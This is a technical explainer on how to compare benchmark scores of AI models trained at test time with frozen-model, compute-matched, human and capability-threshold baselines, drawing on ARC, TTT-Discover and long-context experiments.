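# Comparing the scores of AI models adapted at test time with frozen-model baselines, human baselines and capability thresholds

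## Frozen scores, adapted scores and the numbers they are compared with

An AI model's benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the model gets right. Developers usually measure it with a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) stay the same throughout the test. Some systems instead train during the test, or on similar material shortly before it. Their scores can be much higher, but it isn't obvious what to compare them with, because most published scores are for frozen models, and most of the human averages and safety thresholds used for comparison were published alongside such scores.

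Training a model at test time can more than double its score. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a version of Llama 3, an openly available language model with 8 billion weights, on 400 visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The researcher François Chollet released ARC in 2019 to measure whether a machine can pick up a new rule from a handful of examples. The model solved 18.3% of the puzzles with its weights fixed and 47.1% when it trained on each puzzle for a few minutes before answering. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher score for people, with workers recruited online averaging 60.2% on the same puzzles when given two attempts at each puzzle.

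The first number is a frozen score, which a model gets with its weights fixed throughout the evaluation. The second is an adapted score, which it gets after someone updates its weights for the evaluation, either separately for each task or once for the whole domain. Which score should be compared with the human score of 60.2%? And if a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 40%, would this model require them?

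### Four ways to learn from examples

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a program gives the model some text, measures how little probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower this error, or loss. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. The developer normally stops after a very large number of steps and releases the model.

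In-context learning needs no gradient steps. The user puts a few worked examples $E$ and a new question $q$ in the prompt, and the model, with weights $\theta$, continues the pattern by sampling its answer $a$ from $p_\theta(a \mid E, q)$. The weights don't change, so a score from in-context learning is a frozen score. In 2024 this method worked badly on ARC, even for large models. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 21% and GPT-4o at 9% on the 400 public puzzles with direct prompting.

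Fine-tuning means taking more gradient steps, after the main training, on a smaller and narrower dataset. In domain fine-tuning, that dataset resembles the test, and after one training run the weights stay fixed for every test task. The Llama model that scored 18.3% had already been fine-tuned this way by Akyürek and colleagues, on synthetic puzzles made with code that generates fresh instances of ARC's training tasks. Its score is therefore frozen when compared with 47.1%, but adapted when compared with the score of an off-the-shelf Llama. Calling a score frozen or adapted is clear only if the starting model is also given.

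Test-time training (TTT) updates a model's weights on data built from the test task before the model answers. The model starts each task $d$ from the same weights $\theta_0$, trains to new weights $\theta_d$, and answers with $\theta_d$.

Recent papers also use the name for something rather different. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, give a language model "fast weights", a subset of its weights that changes as it reads its input. *Select-TTT* (2026) writes the basic update as

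$$W_i \leftarrow W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(k_i), v_i\big)$$

which is one gradient step per token. It trains a small internal network $f_W$ to return the vector $v_i$ when it receives the vector $k_i$, both of which the model computes from the token, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. There are no practice puzzles here, and the update draws only on text that the model would have read anyway. In terms of information, a score from such a model is probably closer to a frozen score than to the 47.1% above, even though weights do move. The wider practice of updating weights during deployment is growing fast: *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counted 87 papers on it.

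### Test-time training on one puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of demonstration pairs, typically two to seven, and a test input. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, both up to 30 by 30 cells with up to ten colours. One hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver gets two attempts to produce the exact output grid for the test input.

Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and its rule is that the largest shape turns red. The procedure of Akyürek and colleagues then works as follows.

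1. The program holds out one pair as a pretend test. A and B become the examples and C becomes the question, to which the program already has the answer. It does the same with A and with B held out, and adds versions with the examples in a different order. The answer to the real test input plays no part in this.
2. It makes altered copies of these practice puzzles by rotating, flipping, enlarging or recolouring every grid in a puzzle in the same way. If red becomes green throughout, the rule is now that the largest shape turns green, so each copy is a new puzzle that still makes sense. The team capped the total at 250 practice puzzles per task.
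3. It trains a small adapter on the practice puzzles and leaves the model's own weights alone. The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two much thinner matrices. At the thickness the team chose (a rank of 128), a square matrix with 4,096 rows needs about 1 million trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. Two passes over 250 puzzles in batches of two come to 250 gradient steps.
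4. The adapted model answers the real puzzle several times: in its original form, rotated and flipped, and with the demonstration pairs in two different orders for each form.
5. The program undoes each transformation. If the puzzle went in with a quarter turn, the answer gets a quarter turn back, so that all the answers are comparable.
6. The answers vote. The program picks the most frequent grids within each form of the puzzle, then counts again across all the forms, and the two winners become the two permitted attempts.
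7. The program removes the adapter. This is the reset, and it ensures that nothing the model learned on one puzzle carries over to the next.

Steps 4 to 6 involve no training. A frozen model could also answer rotated puzzles and vote, so the change in weights doesn't account for the whole difference in score between a full TTT pipeline and a single prompted answer.

The headline result, up to six times the accuracy of the fine-tuned baseline, comes from a smaller Llama model with 1 billion weights and a development set of 80 puzzles. The model solved 5 of them frozen and 29 with TTT. The team then tested variations of the procedure. The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the altered copies than with the full procedure, and 11 fewer when it was trained on each pair by itself, without the held-out format of step 1. Training a single adapter on all the test puzzles together (pooled adaptation)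 led to 7 fewer solved, even though that adapter was trained on far more material.

For the 8-billion-weight model, the gain from TTT is less certain than the adapted score. The results table gives 18.3% for the frozen version, but the text reports that TTT raised accuracy from 39.3% to 47.1%, and the frozen model reached 36% on the 80 development puzzles. The 39.3% may have been copied from the wrong row, since the table lists it for a model from another team's system, BARC. If 39.3% is the correct baseline, TTT added about 8 points rather than 29.

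Akyürek and colleagues got their best single-model result, 53.0%, by applying the same procedure to BARC's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. They also combined this with program synthesis, in which a model writes a short program that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs, then runs it on the test input. The combination scored 61.9%, about the human average. They had tuned the method on 80 of the 400 puzzles they reported results on, and the puzzles had been public for years. Chollet and colleagues list the team's entry at 47.5% on a separate set of unpublished puzzles.

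These figures are now out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22 on the same version, using agents that write and test programs. The 2024 case is still useful because the team published both the frozen and adapted scores for one model, along with most of the intermediate results.

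### A score as a function of five arguments

It helps to write a score on a given benchmark as

$$S(\theta_0, A, D, C, k)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, $A$ for the adaptation procedure, $D$ for the data that the procedure uses, $C$ for the computation spent and $k$ for the number of attempts. "Llama 3 scores 47.1% on ARC" leaves out four of the five.

Each argument can change the result a lot. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) varied how much training two small networks built for ARC got before and during the test. Pass@2, the share of puzzles solved within two attempts, ranged from 16.1% to 40.0% for VARC (18 million weights) and from 1.9% to 37.5% for TRM (7 million weights). The table shows TRM results in which only one thing changes at a time. The procedure row instead comes from the 1-billion-weight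 Llama model of Akyürek and colleagues.

| Argument | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Training on ARC's training puzzles beforehand, instead of starting from scratch | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| Procedure | One adapter per puzzle, instead of one for all puzzles | 22 of 80 | 29 of 80 |
| Data | 1,001 variants of each test puzzle instead of 51, with equally many training examples shown | 10.4% | 19.6% |
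| Compute | About 300,000 training examples shown per puzzle instead of 15,000 | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| Attempts | Two instead of one | 35.4% | 37.5% |

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each configuration only once, so a difference of a point or two between configurations could be noise. The large differences are hard to explain as noise, but they also took a lot of compute. The change in the compute row increased the compute used to test all 400 puzzles from about 14 GPU-hours to about 153.

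Freezing the weights rules out gradient steps and training data from the test, but a frozen score still depends on $C$, $k$ and $\theta_0$, and $\theta_0$ may already include domain fine-tuning. Reports often leave these values out because a convention has fixed them. Program search involves no weight updates, yet it can always score higher with more compute, so Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score belongs only to "the combination of an approach plus a compute budget".

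Reports should also state the procedure for a frozen model, because a model can carry information from one step to the next without any change to its weights. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness (the software that passes observations to the model and actions back). In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At the same "high" setting for reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, and the higher score cost less than half as much to produce ($18,817 against $40,705). Both are frozen scores, but the gap between them is bigger than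 the gap between Llama's frozen and adapted scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in an earlier model.

The number of attempts also complicates comparisons, because two common measures treat extra answers differently. Pass@k is the share of tasks for which a grader, who has the right answer, finds at least one correct answer among a model's $k$ attempts. In best-of-N, the system itself chooses one of $N$ sampled answers, using a stated selector such as a vote, a second model or a set of software tests.

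Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try. Its chance of success within $k$ tries is $1 - 0.8^k$, which is 36% for two tries and 89% for ten. Best-of-10 would succeed 89% of the time with a perfect selector, and somewhere between 20% and 89% of the time with a real, useful one. In the best TRM run, for example, the right grid was among the candidates for 50% of the puzzles, but the vote put it in the top two for only 37.5%.

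### Three comparisons

People mostly want a score in order to compare it with something: another model's score, a human baseline or a capability threshold.

Two models can't be compared fairly when their scores come from different test conditions, because the gap then reflects both the difference between the models and the difference in how they were tested. Someone could use Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's grid to show either VARC or TRM ahead by picking a large training budget for one and a small budget for the other. Testers can in principle avoid this by running both models under the same conditions, though that may take a lot of computing time.

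A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Comparing it with a model's score is difficult because some of the conditions for one have no counterpart for the other. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, each participant was given five puzzles after a short tutorial, with no time limit, and learned after every attempt whether it was right. Llama got no such feedback, but it trained on up to 250 practice puzzles for every real one. It's not clear what "the same compute" or "the same data" would mean for a person.

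The number of attempts matters for human baselines too. The human average in that study was 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a newer experiment with 220 people and 75 ARC-type puzzles, likewise found that accuracy rose by 13.3% from the first attempt to the second. Llama's 47.1% with two attempts is almost the same as the human average with one, so a comparison that ignores the number of attempts could present the two as tied.

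A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that ability directly without unacceptable risk, so developers rely on indicator benchmarks, tests whose scores serve as evidence that a threshold is near or crossed. They publish the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. A threshold concerns what people could do with the model once they have it, which may include training it, so a frozen score can be too low even if the testers made no mistakes. An adapted score can be too high if the training taught the model little beyond the test's format, or if it required access that no outside user will ever have.

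Which score to compare with the imaginary 40% line depends on who can change the model's weights. Llama 3's weights are public, and the whole procedure took about seven minutes per puzzle on a single A100, a data-centre chip that anyone can rent, so the company would have to use 47.1%. If it kept the weights private and gave customers no way to fine-tune the model, it could reasonably argue for using 18.3% for as long as the weights stayed secure.

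## How to give a frozen model the same compute

An adapted Llama scored 47.1% on ARC after about seven minutes of work per puzzle. A frozen Llama could have used those minutes to sample hundreds of answers and vote on them, and the adapted score doesn't show how many puzzles it would have solved that way. To separate the effect of the weight updates from the effect of the extra computation, testers need a compute-matched control, which is a frozen run given the same amount of computation as the adapted one.

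There is some evidence that a frozen model could catch up. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on test questions without the correct answers, rewarding responses that seemed likely to be right. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a better way of assigning rewards raised a small model's single-answer accuracy from 20.2% to 24.8%. But its pass@32, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem. Shen and colleagues suggest that in such cases training may make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach. A frozen model might reach the same answers by sampling more, though it would need a way to pick them out. The evidence is indirect, because both versions of the model were adapted. It is also mixed, since pass@32 rose from 77.5% to 92.5% in another of their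 tests.

### Four ways to match

"The same compute" can mean the same number of samples, the same number of arithmetic operations, the same time or the same money. Matching one usually leaves the other three unequal.

Samples are the easiest measure of compute to count. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single hard problem, such as writing a faster program for a graphics chip. The model writes 512 candidate solutions, a program scores them, and one gradient step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After 50 such steps, the result is the best solution found at any point. The frozen control, best-of-25,600, gets the same number of samples (50 × 512), but this comparison leaves out the compute used by the 50 updates. Samples can also differ in length and quality. A second frozen control,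 the search program OpenEvolve, had the same 25,600 samples, but its prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off at the length limit.

A count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the multiplications and additions a model performs, includes the updates and can be worked out on paper, but it leaves out memory. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on several attempts at a problem before writing its own solution. Its peak memory was 22.0 GB, compared with 15.7 GB for a frozen model that read the attempts in its prompt, because training stores gradients and the optimiser's running totals. Someone with a 20 GB graphics card could run the frozen version but not the adapted one, regardless of their FLOP counts.

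Time depends on how much of the work can happen at once. TTT-Discover's 50 steps have to run in order, since each starts from the weights the previous one produced, but a frozen model could generate all 25,600 samples simultaneously on enough chips. An equal-time comparison therefore means little unless it also fixes the hardware. Even on one chip, the same number of operations can take different amounts of time. A model generates text one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory at every step, which often leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle, whereas training processes all the tokens of a text together.

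*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, measures time separately because time "captures hardware and implementation effects that FLOPs miss". Where the goal is to minimise training time, it also caps operations, memory and the number of weights, which seems sensible. Its clock excludes startup, compilation and the first ten updates. These exclusions hardly matter in a long training run, but in a test-time run of 32 updates they would leave almost a third of the updates untimed.

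Price combines chips, memory and time into the one figure a buyer cares about, but it also reflects how a provider chooses to charge. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, although processing an uncached input token and generating an output token take about the same number of operations. Prices also change. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Tinker, the training service Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, raised its price for training one small model from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on 17 July 2026.

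### Counting the operations

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. For each token, a layer with weights $W$ computes $y = Wx$ from an input $x$, using each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which is all that a frozen model needs, therefore takes about $2P$ operations per token, where $P$ is the number of active weights, meaning those the model uses for that token. Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B* page lists 117 billion weights in total for the model used in TTT-Discover, but only 5.1 billion active ones.

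Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each weight changed. Call the gradient of the loss at the layer's output $g$. The program has to compute two products in every layer: $W^\top g$, which carries the error back to the layer below, and $g x^\top$, which gives the gradient for the weights themselves. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so

$$\underbrace{2P}_{Wx} + \underbrace{2P}_{W^\top g} + \underbrace{2P}_{g x^\top} = 6P \text{ operations per token.}$$

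The usual convention is to count an update as three forward passes. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) uses this figure, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets the same total by counting 2 operations for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

With a LoRA adapter, the original weights stay fixed, so the program can skip $g x^\top$ for them. It can't skip $W^\top g$, because the error signal still has to reach the adapters in lower layers. The adapter has so few weights that its own products add little, and the total is about $4P$. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, gives the same ratio, about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

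The count ignores attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This omission matters little for short texts but a lot for very long ones. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one update of all the weights over a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much compute as generating about 120,000 tokens, whereas the simple count would give 300,000. The difference arises partly because each newly generated token attends to the whole text.

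Bansal and colleagues' own method needs less compute. The model reads the text once, stores the results, then trains only the matrices that determine which stored parts it attends to. Each update takes about as much compute as two forward passes over a short span, so 32 updates on 128-token spans are equivalent to 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 tokens of extra reasoning, which is what the frozen control received. In their timing tests, however, they match the same 32 updates with only 77 to 1,434 tokens, depending on the model and the length of the text. The two counts can't both be right, and if the smaller one is, the frozen model had much more compute than the adapted one in the accuracy tests.

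### TTT-Discover's budget

Yuksekgonul and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate the compute that is left out when two methods are matched only on number of samples. An average sample had a prompt of about 3,000 tokens and an output of about 16,000, and a whole run cost around $500. The calculation below is this report's own estimate. It assumes that the model trains once on all 19,000 tokens of every sample and that frozen samples have the same average length, and it ignores the compute used for attention and for scoring candidates.

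| Operations per active weight per token | Generating | Forward pass in training | Carrying the error back | Weight gradients | Total | Frozen samples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 25,600 |
| Trained with an adapter | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 0 | 6 | 76,800 |
| Trained on all weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 102,400 |

TTT-Discover trained an adapter, so best-of-25,600 sampling from the frozen model used about a third as many operations as the adapted run, roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ against 15 × 10¹⁸. If TTT-Discover had trained all the model's weights, the frozen model would have used a quarter as many.

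A factor of three is probably at the low end for the adapted run. Its training objective penalizes drift from the original model, and computing that penalty takes another forward pass with the original weights, which raises the factor to four. The frozen run could also process the shared prompt once and reuse the result for every sample, which would raise the basic factor from 3 to about 3.4. Including attention would raise it too, because an adapter does not reduce the compute needed for attention. However, scoring would take longer for the frozen run. Each candidate program in the mathematics problems may run for ten minutes, so 76,800 samples could need up to 12,800 hours of program time, compared with about 4,300 for the adapted run.

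Matching by money gives the frozen model fewer samples than matching by operations. A copy of Tinker's price list on SkillsMP, a third-party site, lists gpt-oss-120b at $0.18 per million tokens for reading a prompt, $0.44 for generating and $0.52 for training. At those prices the run costs about $447, of which reading and generating account for $194, so the same money buys about 59,000 frozen samples, about 2.3 times as many as the run drew. If the extra pass for the penalty is included and charged at the reading price, the run costs about $535 and the control gets 70,000 samples. The factor is below three because a training token takes twice as many operations as a generated one but costs only 18% more.

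A frozen control doesn't have to run on Tinker, though. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, Tinker lists a price of $0.30 per million generated tokens, while Doubleword charges $0.07 to $0.10. Moving the control to another provider could therefore increase the number of samples by another factor of three or four for the same money.

These factors don't carry over to other methods. For every ARC puzzle, Llama trained twice on 250 practice puzzles, which is 500 texts at 4 operations per weight per token. If a practice puzzle is about as long as a real one with its answer, that training took as much compute as about 1,000 frozen answers. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the whole adapted run took only 1.5 times the operations of sampling its eight attempts, so 12 frozen attempts would match it. The factor is probably so low because the model trained only on the short write-up at the end of each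 attempt, not on the long reasoning before it.

### Costs paid once and costs paid per task

The compute counted so far is needed again for each new task. Some methods also need preparation, which the developer does once. Wu and colleagues first trained their adapter to learn well from other models' attempts, using 12,810 mathematics problems and model solutions written by two leading commercial systems. They leave this preparation out of their operation counts, even though without it the same kind of update gave 5.0% instead of 26.7% on AIME 2026 when all eight attempts were wrong.

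If preparation costs $K$ operations and each task then costs $c$, the cost per task over $n$ tasks is

$$c + \frac{K}{n}.$$

If preparation uses as much compute as 10,000 answers from the frozen model, it adds the equivalent of 100 answers to each task in a 100-task test, but only one answer per task for a company that handles 10,000 tasks. No single value of $n$ is right for everyone, so it makes sense to report $K$ and $c$ separately. *Loopholing All the Way* does something similar for a different kind of model, reporting that fine-tuning added 8% to 35% to the original training compute, depending on its length and settings. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) examines the opposite trade-off, where a developer stops training early and compensates by using more compute per answer. This saves compute overall only while the extra operations at inference stay below those saved in training, so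 a heavily used model justifies more preparation than a rarely used one.

Pretraining compute needs no adjustment when both runs start from the same weights, as they do in TTT-Discover. Domain fine-tuning needs none either if the frozen model has also had it, as the Llama that scored 18.3% had. When only the adapted model has been prepared, the fairest control is a frozen model with comparable preparation. Wu and colleagues included such a control, fine-tuned on the same problems, attempts and solutions.

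The compute used for tuning is easier to overlook. Bansal and colleagues tried six learning rates for their updates and used held-out questions to pick the best one for each dataset. A frozen model has no learning rate to tune, so only the adapted model uses this extra compute, and the tuning has to be repeated for each new dataset if the best setting doesn't transfer.

### Curves instead of single points

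Comparing the two models at one matched compute budget shows which scores higher only at that budget. The frozen model may lead at small budgets and the adapted model at large ones, if training needs a certain number of steps before it helps. The reverse could happen if the updates soon stop helping while more samples keep producing better answers. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one combination of span length and number of updates.

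The frozen model's score at a fixed budget depends on how the model uses that budget. With 8,192 extra tokens per question, one frozen model averaged from 16.4% to 36.6% on the same benchmark, depending on whether it wrote one long chain of reasoning or many short ones, and on how it searched among them. A weak frozen strategy makes weight updates look better than they are, so the frozen curve should show the best strategy the testers could find at each budget.

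With a curve for each method, a reader can compare scores at any budget or see how much computation each method needs to reach a given score. The adapted curve takes little extra work in a run like TTT-Discover, where testers can record the best solution after each of the 50 steps. For best-of-N, they can draw one large set of samples from the frozen model and score random subsets of different sizes. Curves also make the exact conversion factor less important. If the frozen curve is almost flat between 25,600 and 102,400 samples, it hardly matters whether the right factor was three or four.

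## What experiments with matched compute have found

In experiments that give the adapted and frozen models roughly the same compute, weight updates have helped most when the frozen model almost never finds a good answer and a program can grade how close each attempt came. They have helped less, or done harm, when the frozen model already succeeds on a large share of its attempts. The gain also depends on how well the frozen model uses its compute, and several headline figures shrink when it uses a stronger strategy.

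### Searching for one very good solution

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with best-of-25,600 sampling from the same frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, on problems from mathematics, programming and biology. Both methods drew the same number of samples, so TTT-Discover used about three times as many operations. TTT-Discover did better on all eight problems below.

| Problem | Better is | Frozen, best of 25,600 | Adapted |
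|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | lower | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode kernel on an MI300X chip, microseconds | lower | 2,286 | 1,669 |
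| AtCoder fishing-net problem, points | higher | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production-planning problem, points | higher | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene counts in blood cells, score | higher | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and TriMul is an operation used in protein-structure prediction. The gap is largest for the H100 kernel, where the adapted model's version runs 4.6 times as fast as the one from best-of-25,600. But TTT-Discover differs from best-of-25,600 in two ways. It updates the weights, and it starts most new attempts from good earlier solutions rather than from scratch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two changes separately on this kernel. They timed these runs with their own software, so the figures differ slightly from the leaderboard times above.

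| Best runtime, microseconds | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Adapted | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions made the frozen model's best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Weight updates without reuse made it only 1.5% faster. Adding weight updates to reuse, however, gave a further speedup of 1.7 times, which is probably the best estimate of their contribution. This estimate could still be too high, because the frozen run with reuse also had only about a third of the operations. But that run's best kernel stopped improving before the run ended, which suggests that more samples might not have helped much.

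The factor of 1.7 also depends on an unusual training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. TTT-Discover cares only about the best solution, so it gives each attempt $a$ a weight that grows exponentially with its reward $R(a)$:

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R} \text{ over attempts from the same starting solution}}$$

If $\beta$ is 5, an attempt whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 12 times the weight. The gradient step then makes attempts with above-average weights more likely and the rest less likely. With the ordinary objective and the same reuse, the best runtime was 1,986 microseconds, barely better than the frozen model's 2,061. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference this small could be noise.

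A search program that uses a frozen model can also score close to an adapted model. On the gene-count problem, OpenEvolve, which reuses earlier solutions, scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the adapted model and 0.62 for best-of-25,600 sampling. Using OpenEvolve as the baseline instead of best-of-25,600 reduces the adapted model's lead from 0.09 to 0.01, even though OpenEvolve lost many answers to the length limit.

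### How much of a record needed weight updates

The improvement on the Erdős problem can be roughly decomposed, because the frozen model also beat the earlier record. In the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups, A and B, so that the most common difference $a - b$ between a number $a$ in A and a number $b$ in B occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces a difference of −2 twice, while the split {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. For large $n$, the smallest achievable maximum count is approximately a fixed fraction of $n$. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on that fraction, and a smaller upper bound is a better result.

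The earlier record, 0.380924, came from AlphaEvolve, a Google search system that uses frozen models. The improvement on it splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.380924 - 0.380906}_{\text{frozen sampling: } 0.000018} \; + \; \underbrace{0.380906 - 0.380876}_{\text{the rest of TTT-Discover: } 0.000030} \; = \; 0.000048$$

Frozen sampling accounts for 37.5% of the total improvement, so over a third of it needed no weight updates. The other 62.5% includes the effects of reuse and of the extra operations, as well as those of weight updates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report a frozen run with the same reuse on this problem, so the share that needed updates could be much smaller than 62.5%.

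Here too, the improvement credited to adaptation depends on the choice of frozen control. OpenEvolve reached only 0.380965, worse than the earlier record. A tester who used it as the only control would have credited the whole improvement to adaptation.

The 37.5% figure does not hold for other problems. On the first autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how flat a function's convolution with itself can be, best-of-25,600 reached 1.51004, worse than the best human result of 1.50973. Plain sampling therefore accounts for none of the improvement from that human result to the new record of 1.50287.

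Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran TTT-Discover on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and found that adaptation made up for the difference in size on one of two problems. The adapted Qwen3-8B's autocorrelation bound of 1.50525 was better than the larger model's frozen result, but its Erdős bound of 0.380932 was worse.

### When a few samples are enough

A second experiment with gpt-oss-120b and graphics-chip kernels seems to contradict the first. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) used tasks from KernelBench, where a kernel succeeds if it gives correct results and runs faster than a reference version. Barnes first trained the model on 80 similar tasks, and the frozen and adapted models both started from the resulting weights. The frozen model generated 64 samples for each of five test tasks, 320 in total. The adapted model generated 32 per task, was updated once on all five tasks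 together (pooled adaptation), and generated 32 more per task. Barnes also continued some adapted runs for more steps and kept the best checkpoint.

Barnes reports 30.6% for the adapted model, 53.3% for a single frozen sample and 100% for the best of 64 frozen samples. The 30.6% is the share of the adapted model's individual samples that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of tasks on which at least one of 64 samples succeeded, with the best one picked by its measured speed. Speed is a reasonable selector for kernels, since a user can time them too, but Barnes didn't apply it to the adapted model's samples. In the run with a full breakdown by task, the adapted model's success rate after one update ranged from 15.6% to 100% across tasks. At least five of its 32 samples therefore succeeded on each task, and picking the fastest would have given it 100% as well.

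On individual samples the adapted model still did worse, but it's unclear by how much:

- Barnes gives the frozen model's success rate as 53.3% in one place and 39.8% in another, which makes the deficit either 22.7 or 9.2 points.
- On five harder tasks, the frozen model scored 36.9% and the adapted one 16.3%. However, the adapted run's first batch, which the model drew before any update, scored only 17.5%. Training can't explain a gap that was mostly there before it began.
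- A learning rate ten times smaller raised the adapted model's best score from 42.5% to 55.0% in the one run that tested it.

Barnes attributes the poor results to "over-sharpening", in which updates concentrate probability on mediocre kernels that happened to succeed early. This is plausible, and performance did tend to peak after a step or two, but Barnes's direct test of it is less convincing. The correlation between how unlikely a kernel was under the model and how fast it ran moved from −0.20 to −0.28 during training. Taken at face value, this means that the less likely kernels were slower, whereas over-sharpening implies that they should be faster.

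The two experiments' results conflict less than they appear to, because the training recipes were very different. Barnes used an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective and did not reuse earlier solutions. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried that combination for 50 steps, their best kernel took 5,329 microseconds, almost the same as the frozen model's 5,352. Both experiments therefore suggest that plain reinforcement learning on a single kernel problem adds little to sampling. Barnes suggests that TTT-Discover succeeded because its rewards are sparse, but the method's current form works only with continuous rewards, such as kernel speed.

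Barnes also writes that TTT-Discover had no best-of-N comparison at matched compute. This is true if matched compute means an equal number of operations. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues did match the number of samples, as Barnes did when comparing the two strategies.

### Questions with one right answer

The next two methods train the model on text it already has rather than on rewards. The model then produces an answer, which a grader marks against a fixed key.

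Bansal and colleagues tested their query-only updates on questions about long documents. For Qwen3-4B, they report average gains of 12.6 points on the LongBench-v2 benchmark and 14.1 on the ZeroScrolls benchmark over a frozen model that answers without extra compute. The advantage is much smaller over frozen strategies that use the same number of operations, by the team's main count.

| Qwen3-4B, average score | LongBench-v2 | ZeroScrolls |
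|---|---|---|
| Frozen, immediate answer | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Frozen, one long chain of reasoning | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| Frozen, vote over eight shorter chains | 36.6 | 28.2 |
| Adapted | 39.7 | 32.5 |

The adapted model beats the best frozen strategy by 3.1 and 4.3 points. But on LongBench-v2's questions about a single document, it scored 48.0%, compared with 51.8% for a vote over 32 very short chains. The adapted model's advantage could be larger at truly equal compute if the smaller operation count from the team's timing tests is correct.

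Which model scores higher also depends on the length of the text. In one test, the model had to find an error in a log of bank transactions. With 512 tokens of text, the frozen model found it 36.0% of the time by reasoning at length, and the adapted model 28.0%. With 9,560 tokens, the frozen model found it 1.0% of the time and the adapted model 8.4%. In a test with bugs in computer code, the frozen model again scored higher at 512 tokens (50.0% against 45.7%) and lower at 10,000 (10.0% against 20.2%).

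Bansal and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens it has read, according to how well each one matches what it is looking for. Suppose the relevant token has the highest match score, but $m$ irrelevant tokens score within $\Delta$ of it. The share of attention on the relevant token is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}.$$

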